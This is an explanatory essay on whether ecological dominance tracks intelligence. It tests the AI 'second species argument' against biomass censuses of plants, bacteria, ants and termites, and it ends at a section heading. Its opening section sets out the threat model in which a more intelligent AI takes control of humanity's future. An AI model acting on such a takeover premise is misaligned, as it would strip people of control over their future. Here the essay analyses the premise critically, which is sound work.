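# Whether ecological dominance across species tracks intelligence

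## The claim, and how dominance and intelligence are measured

Ecological dominance is the position of a species, or a group of related species, that holds a large share of the living matter, energy or space in an ecosystem, or that can determine which other species persist there. Humans are the usual example, and their dominance is usually attributed to their intelligence. Biologists can test that explanation on other species by asking whether more intelligent animals are generally more dominant. The answer also matters to the debate about artificial intelligence, because several writers use the explanation as a premise. They reason that if intelligence gave humans control of the planet, a machine more intelligent than humans could take that control from them.

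### The second species argument

AI Impacts, a research project on the long-run effects of AI, sets this reasoning out in numbered premises on its wiki, under the name "second species argument". In AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future) the steps are roughly these:

1. Humans dominate other animal species, to the point of driving some of them extinct, mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities.
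   - 1.1. Humans hold a unique position: when people and other animals want the same land for different uses, people tend to get their way.
   - 1.2. They hold that position because they are more cognitively capable.
2. So if some other "species" came along that surpassed people in these abilities, people would no longer control the future, and most of what could have made it valuable would be lost.
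3. AI will take over from humans as the most cognitively able "species".

The wiki page implies the conclusion that AI will dominate humans. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) states it outright. Its opening premise is also worded differently, attributing human dominance to superior "cognitive and coordination abilities". Including coordination matters because a group can coordinate well even if its members are not individually clever, as an ant colony does.

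Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls the same worry the gorilla problem. In a passage from his book *Human Compatible*, reproduced in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, he describes human control over other species as "a result of our intelligence". He notes that the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human line some ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have only as much future as humans allow them. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) explains how intelligence led to this power. In his account, fairly small changes in the size and organisation of the ancestral brain brought a large gain in cognition, which let humans think abstractly, communicate complex thoughts and accumulate knowledge over generations. Better technology followed, then farming, then denser populations that produced and spread more ideas. The book's published abstract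 also includes the gorilla comparison, that the fate of gorillas depends more on humans than on gorillas themselves.

Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, called his version the "second species" argument. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks.) He also explains human dominance through groups, arguing that intelligence lets humans coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology, which give them more control over the world than any other species has. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith opened a 2024 series of essays with the argument. He reduces it to one premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species "more powerful than humans", and a conclusion, "That's scary." He calls this "very far from airtight logic" but likes it as an intuition pump.

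Carlsmith's premise starts from the power of the newcomers and does not mention intelligence, so no fact about elephants or ants could refute it. Ngo likewise defends four claims that don't concern other animals: people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, the goals will conflict with human ones, and the AIs will end up controlling humanity's future. Russell's version and the one on the wiki do use animals, as evidence that intelligence leads to control. The key claim there is premise 1.2, that human dominance is due to superior cognitive ability.

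The wiki page also includes an objection to the claim. Elephants are far more intelligent than moths, so they should dominate moths if intelligence generally brings dominance, yet it is hard to name a sense in which they do. Grace and Young make the same point with beetles.

This is a good objection to a general law but a weaker one to premise 1.2, which concerns only one species. Someone could hold that intelligence made humans dominant and that elephants have too little of it, or cannot do much with it without speech and hands. Elephants also hardly compete with moths for anything. Two more objections on the wiki concern the word "cognitive". One is that a calculator is better at arithmetic than any human but is not dominant, so anyone making the claim has to specify which abilities count. The other is that human power may come from stored and shared culture, with individual minds contributing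 much less than the premise implies.

### Four senses of dominance

The biologist E. O. Wilson distinguished dominance from success in *Success and Dominance in Ecosystems* (1990). He defined success as the evolutionary longevity of a clade (a species and its descendants), and dominance as abundance through which a clade controls the appropriation of biomass and energy. By this definition the tuatara, a lizard-like reptile from New Zealand and the last survivor of an order more than 200 million years old, is successful but not dominant. *Homo sapiens* is enormously abundant but only about 300,000 years old. McShea (2023) adds in *Evolutionary Success* that "success" is a value term and needs a standard, and that for any proposed standard, such as population size, technology or ecological dominance itself, it is easy to imagine a culture that values the opposite. Dominance is easier to define,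 as long as the kind of dominance is specified.

The simplest kind of dominance is abundance, which ecologists measure by counting individuals or by estimating biomass, the total mass of living matter in a group. They give biomass as carbon or as wet weight, which differ several-fold because living bodies are mostly water. Abundance is close to what Wilson means by dominance, and his example is the eusocial insects: ants, termites, and the bees and wasps whose colonies have a caste of workers that do not breed. In the pages of his book reproduced in Contrapunk's *Day 309* (2016), he puts them at 2% of known insect species and more than half of insect biomass, though he concedes that measurements exist for few places and that he is relying partly on impression. That 2% is about 13,000 species. Humans are one species, so comparing "ants" with "humans" favors the ants by counting several thousand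 species against one.

Share of energy differs from share of biomass because a gram of small animal uses energy faster than a gram of large animal. Under the common rule that metabolic rate rises with the three-quarter power of body mass, a gram of mouse uses roughly twenty times as much energy as a gram of elephant, so equal weights of the two would take very unequal shares of the food. In *Energy and Evolution*, the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen defined fitness wholly by trophic energy, the energy that organisms get by feeding, and proposed as a law that natural selection maximises the part of it that goes into growth and reproduction. The usual measure for humans is human appropriation of net primary production (HANPP), the share of yearly plant growth that people harvest or prevent.

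A species can also dominate by displacing competitors. In *behavioral dominance vs numerical dominance vs ecological dominance* (2024), a blogger who watches ants in central Florida describes the fire ant *Solenopsis invicta* taking over food baits that masses of other ants already surrounded. Its larger workers ran at the crowd. Another invader, *Pheidole megacephala*, holds baits by calling up its big-headed soldiers. Wilson describes a slower displacement, in which social insects pushed solitary ones out of the best nest sites and left them remote twigs and wood that is too wet, too dry or too crumbly. Displacement is always relative to a particular rival and resource, and among the Florida ants, size, weapons and aggression decide it.

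The second species argument needs control over whether other species survive. Premise 1.1, about who prevails when humans and animals want the same land, and Russell's remark about the gorillas are both claims about this kind of control. Causing extinctions is not quite enough, because control includes being able to let another species live. In an essay in the magazine Noema, critics of the argument reply that less intelligent species have often wiped out more intelligent ones. Their example is the Late Devonian, when the rapid diversification of plants changed the atmosphere and helped cause the loss of three-quarters of all species. This counts against the view that only intelligent species destroy others, but the plants were many lineages rather than one species, and no plant could have spared another species.

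### Measuring intelligence

In comparisons between animals, the most useful definition of intelligence is an individual's ability to solve new problems and to learn. What a colony or a culture achieves together needs a separate name, because otherwise the objection about culture cannot be stated.

AI researchers often use a broader definition. Ngo adapts his from the computer scientist Shane Legg, who defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A reader commenting on Ngo's essay objected that this wording makes being smarter always better by definition, and preferred to leave that as an empirical question. The objection is a serious one in ecology. Rats thrive in a wide range of environments, and if that alone made them intelligent, the claim that intelligence brings dominance could hardly be false. Ngo's own wording, "cognitive tasks", at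 least excludes brute strength.

Nobody can give a moth and an elephant the same exam, so biologists fall back on stand-ins. The commonest is relative brain size, usually in the form of the encephalization quotient (EQ), which is an animal's actual brain mass divided by the brain mass one would expect from its body. In the classic formula of the palaeontologist Harry Jerison, with both masses in grams:

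EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

A 65-kilogram person has an expected brain mass of about 194 grams and an actual brain mass of about 1,400 grams, for an EQ a little above 7. A five-tonne elephant has an expected brain mass of about 3,500 grams and an actual brain mass of about 4,600 grams, for an EQ of 1.3.

EQ gives some animals implausible rankings. *Modified formulas for calculation of encephalization* lists the chimpanzee at 2.2–2.5, the gorilla at 1.4–1.7 and the fox at 1.6. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) notes that the African elephant scores about the same as a walrus, a camel or a squirrel, and that capuchin monkeys outscore the great apes although the apes behave more flexibly. One cause may be that bodies change size faster than brains do. *Why big brains?* (2021) reports that carnivore brains seem to lag behind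 carnivore bodies over evolutionary time, so a lineage that recently shrank would score well even if its brain had not grown. Among non-human primates, plain brain size predicts cognitive performance better than EQ does, a result that *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* describes as counterintuitive. But plain brain size puts whales and elephants above humans.

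Neuron counts promise something more direct, since neurons do the processing. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted them in the brain of one adult male African elephant, and the winner changes with the row one reads:

| Measure | Human | African elephant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brain mass | about 1,400 g | 4,619 g |
| EQ | 7–8 | 1.3 |
| Neurons in the whole brain | 86 billion | 257 billion |
| Neurons in the cerebral cortex | 16.3 billion | 5.6 billion |

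The elephant has 97.5% of its neurons in the cerebellum, where they may serve the trunk and infrasound communication. Herculano-Houzel had earlier proposed that the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum was the best correlate of cognitive ability. The elephant has about three times as many of these as the human, and the 2014 paper favours the cortex alone. There may be good reasons for the change, but it fits a pattern of preferring measures that put humans first. The same team remarks that EQ became the favoured proxy because it singles out humans, who have by far the largest value. If researchers prefer a measure of intelligence because humans come top on it, the observation that the most powerful species is also the most intelligent partly follows from that choice.

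Neuron counts also depend on the method. Stereology counts cells in sampled slices of tissue and extrapolates to the whole. Herculano-Houzel's isotropic fractionator grinds the tissue into an even suspension, stains the cell nuclei and counts them in small samples. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (2014), biologists using stereology found twice as many neurons in the neocortex of the long-finned pilot whale as in that of humans. They point out that if neuron number alone determined cognitive ability, this whale would be cognitively superior to every other species studied. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, used the isotropic fractionator and got 3.2 billion cortical neurons for the minke whale, compared with 12.8 billion from stereology. Their method predicts only about 3 billion for the pilot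 whale too. The team suspects that the stereologists sampled too little tissue. That seems plausible, though the new figure comes from doubling the count for half of one animal's brain, and high whale counts would undermine the team's theory linking cortical neurons to cognition.

Innovation rates are based on behaviour. Researchers collect published reports of wild animals doing something new, such as eating an unfamiliar food or using a tool, and compare the totals between species or families. Species that more people watch tend to have more reports. A garden bird watched by thousands of people will have more recorded innovations than a rainforest bird that only three ornithologists have studied, and adjusting for the number of published papers only roughly corrects this bias.

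Problem-solving tests give several species the same task, so the results depend less on what an observer happens to see, but the ranking of species then depends on the task. *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs* found that lemur species from larger groups did better on a test of social cues but no better on a non-social test. Neither relative nor absolute brain size predicted the social scores, and the slope was negative for both. The sample of species was small, but the results suggest that a species with a large brain can score poorly on a test, and that a species can have no obvious single place on a scale of intelligence.

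### What "tracks" could mean

Even with perfect measurements, the claim that dominance tracks intelligence has three readings.

The most ambitious version of the claim is that intelligence and dominance are correlated across all species. If every species from bacteria to blue whales were ranked by intelligence and then by dominance, in whichever sense, the two rankings should roughly agree.

A more modest version of the claim is that intelligence helps a species when other things are equal, as they roughly are between close relatives. Two parrots of the same genus have similar bodies, diets and life histories, so if the larger-brained one regularly spreads further or displaces the other, intelligence is a plausible cause. A parrot and a beetle differ so much that breeding speed or body size can outweigh the effect of intelligence.

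Another reading is that intelligence does little for dominance until it reaches a threshold where something new becomes possible, perhaps language or the accumulation of technique, and then it does a great deal. Only humans have crossed that threshold. Comparing other species, such as elephants and moths, can't refute this reading, and it is hard to test because humans are the only case. Humans also differ from other animals in their hands, long childhoods and tolerance of strangers, any of which could explain their dominance.

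Comparing moths, gorillas and humans shows how the readings differ. Gorillas are more intelligent than moths on any sensible measure, but moths vastly outnumber them and are not known to have lost any ground to them, which counts against the correlation. Humans and gorillas are close relatives, the human cortex has about twice as many neurons as the gorilla's, and the survival of gorillas depends on what people decide. All of these facts fit both the claim about relatives and the threshold.

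One pair of relatives is weak evidence, though, because the relatives reading and the threshold reading agree about any pair that includes humans. They differ over pairs without humans, such as a large-brained parrot and its smaller-brained cousin arriving on the same island. If the more intelligent relative usually does better, then each increase in intelligence tends to bring some advantage, and there is some reason to expect this to continue above the human level. If it usually doesn't, the threshold reading remains, with only humans above the threshold, and that by itself leaves open whether a still more intelligent newcomer would gain anything more.

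## How microbes and plants dominate without nervous systems

Plants and bacteria make up about 95% of all living matter, though neither has a nervous system. Some bacteria swim towards food, and a few botanists argue that plants can learn, but both groups rank at or near the bottom on any measure of an individual's ability to solve new problems. If dominance tracked intelligence across all species, they would hold a marginal place in nature.

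### The census of living matter

That share comes from *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018), which estimated the mass of every kingdom of life from hundreds of earlier studies. Most of those studies covered small samples, such as the cells in bottles of seawater from a known depth. To estimate global totals, the team looked for a variable known worldwide, such as temperature, that predicts local density, and used it to fill in unsampled places. They multiplied counts by a typical weight per individual to get mass, and where independent methods disagreed they usually took the geometric mean. They gave the results in gigatonnes (billions of tonnes) of carbon, or Gt C.

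| Group | Biomass (Gt C) | Uncertainty (multiply or divide by) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plants | 450 | 1.2 |
| Bacteria | 70 | 10 |
| Fungi | 12 | 3 |
| Archaea (single-celled, distinct from bacteria) | 7 | 13 |
| Protists (amoebas, many algae and others) | 4 | 4 |
| Animals | 2 | 5 |
| – of which humans | 0.06 | not given |
| Viruses | 0.2 | 20 |
| All life | 550 | 1.7 |

The total biomass of bacteria could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 700 Gt C, because few people have drilled into the deep aquifers and seabed where most bacteria live. Plant biomass is better known, since scientists can check forest inventories against satellite measurements of tree height. Allowing for these uncertainties, Bar-On and colleagues put the probability that plants outweigh every other kingdom at about 90%. Even at the low end of their range, bacteria outweigh humans by more than a hundred times.

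Much of this biomass is relatively inactive. Stems and trunks, mostly wood, make up about 70% of plant biomass. About 90% of bacterial biomass is deep underground, in cells that take from several months to thousands of years to replace themselves. Without the stems, trunks and deep bacteria, about 150 Gt C of leaves and roots and about 9 Gt C of bacteria remain, so plants would still outweigh bacteria, and bacteria would still outweigh humans.

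### From energy to abundance

An organism becomes abundant by capturing energy and materials and turning them into more of itself. Plants, algae and cyanobacteria (bacteria that photosynthesise as plants do) capture light and use it to build sugars, written in shorthand as

CO₂ + H₂O → CH₂O + O₂

Some other microbes get energy from chemical reactions, such as the one between hydrogen and carbon dioxide, and the rest live on matter that other organisms made. Enzymes catalyze each step, and natural selection has shaped them without any individual learning anything.

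While energy and materials last, each cell produces new cells at a steady rate, so the population grows exponentially:

N(t) = N₀ e^(rt)

Here N₀ is the starting number, t is time and r is the growth rate per individual. The population doubles every ln 2 / r. Biologists call the highest growth rate a species can reach r_max, and animals with large brains tend to have a low r_max.

The ocean cyanobacterium *Prochlorococcus*, less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, illustrates the formula. In *Future ocean warming may cause large reductions in Prochlorococcus biomass and productivity*, Ribalet, Dutkiewicz and colleagues (2025) measured single cells in seawater on 90 research cruises and estimated growth rates from changes in cell size over the day. Neither their rates nor earlier published ones exceeded 1.6 per day, which corresponds to a doubling time of about 10.5 hours and is slow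 for a bacterium. *Drivers of Microbial Carbon Fluxes Variability in Two Oligotrophic Mediterranean Coastal Systems* gives the carbon content of a *Prochlorococcus* cell as about 32 femtograms (a femtogram is 10⁻¹⁵ grams). If one such cell and its descendants kept doubling every 10.5 hours, they would match the mass of all life on Earth in about 45 days.

They run out of something first. Suppose that a millilitre of seawater holds 1,000 cells and enough phosphate to build 255,000 more, and that nothing eats them:

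| Hours | Cells | Phosphate left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 42 | 16,000 | 94% |
| 73.5 | 128,000 | 50% |
| 84 | 256,000 | none |

After three days half the phosphate remains, and the cells use it up in one more doubling. Twice as much phosphate would have allowed roughly one more doubling, which takes ten and a half hours. A strain that grew twice as fast would have reached the limit in 42 hours, but with the same 256,000 cells, because the final number depends on the supply and on how much each cell needs. When two strains compete for the phosphate, the faster-growing one gets more of it.

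Flombaum, Gallegos and colleagues (2013), in *Present and future global distributions of the marine Cyanobacteria Prochlorococcus and Synechococcus*, modelled the global population from over 35,000 counts. Their highest monthly average, 280,000 cells per millilitre, is close to the invented figure above. In their data, though, temperature and light predicted abundance, and nutrient concentrations added little. Nutrients could still limit the population, since cells can take up a scarce nutrient as fast as it arrives. Grazers and viruses also kill cells about as fast as they divide, so a fast-growing species is not always abundant. Ribalet and colleagues found that between 19 and 28 °C division speeds up while peak abundance stays flat, which suggests that deaths rise at a similar rate.

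Land plants also run out of space. Once leaves cover the ground, a new leaf mostly shades an old one, so a plant gains by growing taller than its neighbours, which takes wood. Because wood lasts, it adds greatly to biomass, which equals yearly production multiplied by how long the product survives. Land and sea produce roughly equal amounts of new plant matter each year, yet Bar-On and colleagues count about 470 Gt C of life on land and 6 in the sea. Ocean plankton live for days, so about 1 Gt C of producers there feeds some 5 Gt C of consumers. Trees therefore look far more dominant over plankton by biomass than by share of energy.

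### The smallest and the largest bodies

Both routes, small cells with small needs and large bodies made of durable material, appear when biomass is sorted by body size. In *The sizes of life*, Tekwa, Catalano and colleagues (2023) combined biomass estimates for 36 groups of free-living organisms with the smallest, typical and largest body sizes in each group. They found one peak near 10⁻¹⁵ grams of carbon, mostly bacteria and archaea, and another near 10⁷ grams, or ten tonnes, mostly trees. Biomass per tenfold range of body size was about 15 Gt C at the first peak, about 65 Gt C at the second, and only about 1 Gt C between 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻² grams. A person contains about 8 kilograms of carbon, roughly a thousandth as much as an organism at the upper peak. Animals with brains contribute almost nothing to either peak.

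The two peaks are uncertain because the error on the biomass at most sizes is one to two orders of magnitude, as large as the gap between the peaks and the middle. Tekwa and colleagues say that the data cannot settle whether the peaks are real. They estimate about 19 Gt C for bacteria deep underground, where the 2018 census implied about 60, so the lower peak could still change considerably. The upper peak depends partly on counting a clone of grass, joined by its roots, as one individual. Still, two peaks fit the data better than a straight line (R² of 0.86 against 0.56), and they remain when wood and dormant microbes are excluded.

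In the ocean alone, by contrast, Hatton, Heneghan and colleagues (2021) estimated that each tenfold size class held about 1 Gt of life in wet weight before industrial fishing, with more for bacteria and less for whales. Their reconstruction, *The global ocean size spectrum from bacteria to whales*, suggests that no body size, and so no brain size, had a general advantage there.

### One species against whole kingdoms

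These figures compare one species with entire kingdoms, but humans are near the top when compared species by species. There are several hundred thousand plant species, so the average one holds perhaps a thousandth of a gigatonne of carbon, and humans hold about fifty times as much. Hatton and colleagues put human biomass at about 0.4 Gt wet weight (equivalent to the 0.06 Gt C in the census) and rank it among the largest of any vertebrate species.

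Antarctic krill, a single species of small crustacean, has a biomass of about 0.05 Gt C according to the 2018 census, close to the 0.06 Gt C of humans. Cattle are in the same range because people breed them. At most 7,500 plant species could each outweigh humans, since 7,500 times 0.06 Gt C equals total plant biomass. Some almost certainly do, because a few conifer species cover much of the northern forest, and any species with more than 1/7,500 of total plant biomass outweighs humans.

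Species are harder to define among microbes. Flombaum and colleagues estimate that the ocean holds 2.9 × 10²⁷ cells of *Prochlorococcus*. At 32 femtograms of carbon each, these cells contain about 0.09 Gt C, about 1.5 times as much as humanity. But *Prochlorococcus* is a genus. According to *Single cell genomes of Prochlorococcus, Synechococcus, and sympatric microbes*, its members together carry more than 80,000 different genes, though each cell has only 2,000 to 3,000. One of its 12 clades would be a fairer match for *Homo sapiens*. *Diverse Subclade Differentiation Attributed to the Ubiquity of Prochlorococcus High-Light-Adapted Clade II* reports that the clade HLII makes up over 90% of *Prochlorococcus* in tropical open oceans. On that basis, HLII may well contain about as much carbon as all people do.

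SAR11, a group of bacteria that live on dissolved organic matter, is even more numerous, at 2.4 × 10²⁸ cells according to *Co-culture and biogeography of Prochlorococcus and SAR11*. It made up about a third of all bacteria and archaea in the surface samples of *Quantitative metagenomics for marine prokaryotes and photosynthetic eukaryotes*. Its total biomass is less certain because it depends on how much carbon each cell contains. At 12 femtograms per cell, a standard value for bacteria of this kind, SAR11 would have about five times the biomass of humanity. Tekwa and colleagues list a member of the group as the smallest marine bacterium, at 0.55 femtograms, and if every cell were that small, the total would be about a fifth of human biomass.

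*Prochlorococcus* and SAR11 each far outnumber any animal. *Prochlorococcus* also takes a large share of the energy. Flombaum and colleagues estimate that it fixes about 4 Gt C a year, which is 8.5% of the ocean's net production and over forty times its own weight. SAR11 does not make its own food by photosynthesis, so it takes a large share of the energy only as a consumer. Neither controls other species in any strong sense. Much of the open-ocean food web depends on *Prochlorococcus*, but the cells cannot withhold what they produce, and another cyanobacterium could partly replace them. In the model of Ribalet and colleagues, warming cuts *Prochlorococcus* production in the tropics by 17–51% by the end of the century, while its relative *Synechococcus* increases.

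Neither of those two relatives has any cognition, and which one is dominant depends on whether dominance means cell numbers, range or energy. *Synechococcus* has about a quarter as many cells as *Prochlorococcus*. Its cells are more adaptable, with more capacity to regulate their genes, and it ranges into coastal and subpolar waters where *Prochlorococcus* is scarce. Flombaum and colleagues estimate that *Synechococcus* also fixes twice as much carbon, although they warn that the rates are very uncertain.

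### How cyanobacteria changed the atmosphere

Much older cyanobacteria did displace their rivals, and in doing so they changed the whole planet by releasing oxygen. For roughly the first half of Earth's history, the air held almost none. Volcanoes released sulphur dioxide, and ultraviolet light broke it up into products with unusual proportions of sulphur isotopes, which settled into rocks. This signal almost vanishes from rocks younger than about 2.3 billion years. *Atmospheric oxygen and methane on the early Earth* (Kasting and Ji, 2025) explains that once oxygen passed about a hundred-thousandth of today's level, nearly all the sulphur dioxide would have turned to sulphate, mixing the products and erasing the signal. The exact chemistry behind the signal is still disputed, but other evidence agrees on the timing, including red, rusted sediments that become common only afterwards. Geologists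 call this rise in oxygen the Great Oxidation Event. Estimates of how far oxygen rose range from 1% to 40% of today's level, according to *Marine phosphorus and atmospheric oxygen were coupled during the Great Oxidation Event*.

Cyanobacteria were the source, but they may have been releasing oxygen for up to 600 million years before it accumulated, according to the evidence that *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event* reviews. Olejarz, Iwasa and colleagues (2021), in *The Great Oxygenation Event as a consequence of ecological dynamics*, offer an explanation based on competition. Older photosynthetic bacteria took electrons from dissolved iron and released no oxygen. Cyanobacteria take theirs from water, which is plentiful but costs more energy to split. Both needed phosphate. If iron arrives at rate f₁ and phosphate at rate f₂, and c is the reproductive rate of cyanobacteria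 (all in the model's own units), the older bacteria keep cyanobacteria out as long as

f₁ − f₂ > (c + 1)(c − 1)/c

The older bacteria consume iron and phosphate together, so when iron is plentiful they can reduce phosphate to a level too low for cyanobacteria to grow. When iron decreases or phosphate increases, the older bacteria run short of iron first and leave some phosphate unused. With c = 10 and f₂ = 80, this switch happens when f₁ falls below 89.9.

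Oxygen then further weakens the older bacteria by rusting the remaining iron out of the water. If natural processes remove oxygen slowly enough, cyanobacteria take over suddenly, and a moderate recovery in the iron supply does not reverse the takeover. The model assumes that the older bacteria had the advantage wherever iron was available. Olejarz and colleagues infer this from modern waters with light but no oxygen, where such bacteria still dominate. Other researchers think geology alone triggered the rise in oxygen, for example through a change in volcanic gases. Even in the competitive account, cyanobacteria depended on a slow shift in ocean chemistry that they did not cause.

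The oxygen that cyanobacteria released affected every other form of life. Garcia-Pichel, Lombard and colleagues (2019) point out in *Timing the Evolutionary Advent of Cyanobacteria and the Later Great Oxidation Event* that oxygen is toxic, but it also allowed animals and other oxygen-breathing organisms to flourish. Cyanobacteria have therefore had a greater effect than any animal on which species could survive. They could not stop the change, direct it or spare a rival, and it took at least tens of millions of years. Humans have changed life much faster. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that plants, the kingdom with the most biomass, have lost about half of it since civilisation began.

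## How ants and termites dominate through colonies

Ants and termites have brains, unlike plants and bacteria, but an ant's brain has fewer than a million neurons. Wilson still considered social insects dominant on land, partly because he had the impression that they make up more than half of insect biomass. Ecologists have since collected enough field counts to check that impression.

### How many ants and termites there are

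Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues (2022), in *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth*, drew on 489 studies. The most useful ones counted every ant in the leaf litter on a measured patch of ground. The team averaged these counts for each biome (a zone of similar climate and vegetation, such as tropical savanna), multiplied by the biome's area and added up the results, which gave about 3 quadrillion (3 × 10¹⁵) ants foraging on the ground. Other researchers had fogged tree canopies with insecticide and counted the ants that fell, and their data brought the number of foragers to roughly 4.4 quadrillion. Most of a colony stays in the nest, so the team assumed that foragers are 22% of all ants:

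4.4 quadrillion × 100/22 ≈ 20 quadrillion ants

At 0.62 milligrams of carbon per ant, the world's ants contain 12.3 million tonnes of carbon (Mt C), more than all wild birds and mammals combined and about a fifth as much as humans.

The published margins, ±5 quadrillion ants and ±3.1 Mt C, come from scatter among the samples and leave out much of the uncertainty. The total omits underground species, boreal forests, larvae and queens. Fayle and Klimes (2022), in *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*, point out that fogging from the ground misses most canopy ants. At one site it caught 40 ants per square metre, while fogging at every level of the canopy caught 806. But ant ecologists probably prefer to work in undisturbed habitats, which would make the total too high.

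A second census used measurements from about 500 sites and covered termites as well. Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, estimated 25 million tonnes of soil ants in dry weight and 100 million tonnes of termites. Carbon is about half of dry weight, so the results compare with human biomass as follows:

| Group | Biomass (Mt C) | Plausible range |
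| --- | --- | --- |
| All ants (Schultheiss and colleagues) | 12 | 9–15 |
| Soil ants (Rosenberg and colleagues) | about 12 | 5–25 |
| Termites (Rosenberg and colleagues) | about 50 | 25–85 |
| Humans (the 2018 census) | 60 | not given |

Wilson may well have been right. In the second census, ants and termites make up about 55% of the 200 million tonnes (dry weight) of soil arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and mites. Insects as a whole make up about two-thirds. Another 50 million tonnes of arthropods live above ground, most of them probably insects. If these are included, ants and termites make up about 60% of all insect biomass. But the above-ground figure is weak, because fogging misses caterpillars that cling to leaves. If it were 200 million tonnes, which Rosenberg and colleagues consider possible, ants and termites would make up about a third of insect biomass.

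These totals cover thousands of species. *Ant Diversity and Stratification in an Amazonian Rainforest* reports 494 ant species from a single study. There are roughly 15,700 named ant species and subspecies, which average about 800 tonnes of carbon each. Humans hold about 77,000 times that average. *Termite Species Distribution and Flight Periods on Oahu, Hawaii* gives a total of about 3,000 termite species, which average about 17,000 tonnes each.

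Ants and termites also process far more material than their own weight. Ants dig up as much as 13 tonnes of soil per hectare in a year. The Oahu paper cites an estimate that termites process 50–100% of dead plant matter in the tropics, though the upper end can be true only in some places, since fungi and fire also consume some of it.

### Why workers give up breeding

Most workers in these colonies never reproduce, and at first sight natural selection should remove any gene that makes its carrier sterile. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed how such a gene can spread. Relatives carry copies of the same genes, so a gene for helping can gain more copies through the relatives that the helper raises than it loses through the offspring she gives up. For a worker choosing, in effect, between raising siblings and raising offspring, Hamilton's rule becomes

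(relatedness to siblings) × b > (relatedness to offspring) × c

where b is the number of extra siblings that survive because she helps and c is the number of offspring she would otherwise have raised. Relatedness is the share of genes that two animals have in common by recent descent.

Suppose a young female ant could either raise four offspring alone or help her mother raise six more young than her mother could alone. She is related to her offspring by 0.5. A male ant has only one set of chromosomes and passes all of it to each daughter, so full sisters are related by 0.75, but a sister and brother by only 0.25. If the extra siblings are half female and half male, the average is 0.5. Weighted by relatedness, helping yields 0.5 × 6 = 3 and breeding yields 0.5 × 4 = 2, so a gene for helping spreads.

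If the mother had mated with ten males, most of the sisters would be half-sisters. Average relatedness to siblings would drop to about 0.28, helping would be worth only 1.65, and the gene would spread only if helping added at least eight siblings. This is one reason biologists think colony life began in families with one mother and one father. Queens of some species, such as leafcutter ants, now mate with several males, but their workers lost the ability to mate long ago, so they give up little by helping.

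The high relatedness of ant sisters once looked like the main explanation for sterile workers, but their low relatedness to brothers cancels it out, and termites evolved sterile workers with two sets of chromosomes in both sexes. The benefit term in the inequality, b, probably matters as much as relatedness. It is large when workers can defend the nest and survivors can finish raising the young of a sister who dies.

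Once workers no longer breed, a colony leaves descendants only through its new queens and males. *Human group size puzzle* therefore compares the evolution of these colonies to that of multicellular organisms, and contrasts them with groups of mammals or birds, whose members are much less closely related.

### How a colony divides its work

In many ant species young workers nurse the larvae and older ones forage, and some species also have castes with different bodies, such as large-headed soldiers. No ant assigns the jobs. The usual model gives each worker a threshold θ for each task, and makes her chance of starting work depend on the strength s of a stimulus, such as the smell of hungry larvae:

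chance of responding = s² / (s² + θ²)

For example, when the stimulus is at 10, a worker with a threshold of 10 has a 50% chance of feeding the larvae at each encounter, and a worker with a threshold of 40 has a 6% chance. The feeding keeps the stimulus low, so the second worker mostly does something else. If a predator eats the workers with low thresholds, the larvae go hungry and the stimulus climbs. When it reaches 40, the second worker's chance rises to 50%, so the colony replaces its nurses without any ant knowing how many there are.

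Bigger colonies tend to have a more elaborate division of labour. Bell-Roberts, Turner and colleagues (2024), in *Larger colony sizes favoured the evolution of more worker castes in ants*, found that colony size itself promoted new castes. But larger size does not automatically make tasks easier to allocate. In the computer model in *Costs of task allocation with local feedback*, colonies of all sizes matched workers to tasks equally fast when the amount of work grew in proportion to the workforce. The model left out economies of scale and direct communication, both of which real ants have.

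### From one scout to a trail

A foraging trail begins with a scout wandering more or less at random. When she finds food, she returns to the nest and touches her abdomen to the ground at intervals, leaving small amounts of a scent called a pheromone. Some nestmates follow the scent to the food, feed, and add more on the way back. The scent evaporates, so the trail lasts only while enough ants return from feeding to renew it.

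In the 1980s Jean-Louis Deneubourg's group in Brussels measured how this leads to a choice. They gave Argentine ants a bridge with two equal branches and counted the crossings. If A ants have already used one branch and B ants the other, the chance that the next ant takes the first branch came out close to

P = (20 + A)² / ((20 + A)² + (20 + B)²)

A small lead, which may arise by luck, then grows:

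| Ants so far on first branch | Ants so far on second branch | Chance that the next ant takes the first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 5 | 59% |
| 60 | 20 | 80% |
| 200 | 30 | 95% |

When one branch is shorter, the first ants to take it return first and mark it twice before the others come back, so traffic usually settles on the shorter route without any ant comparing the two lengths.

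The same feedback can keep a colony on a worse food source. If black garden ants have built a strong trail to a weak sugar solution and experimenters then offer a richer one, the ants mostly keep visiting the weak one. National Geographic describes work by Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt, who found that colonies of *Temnothorax*, a genus of tiny ants that often move nests, are better than single ants at choosing between two nest sites of nearly equal quality, but worse when one site is clearly superior.

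Colonies can also improve with experience. In *Non-spatial information on the presence of food elevates search intensity*, researchers had colonies of a desert ant search a branching maze three times, half an hour apart, and wiped away any scent between runs. Three such runs are enough for colonies of that species to solve the maze much faster. Part of the improvement came from workers searching harder after meeting successful foragers in the nest, even without information about the route.

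### Farming leaves and digesting wood

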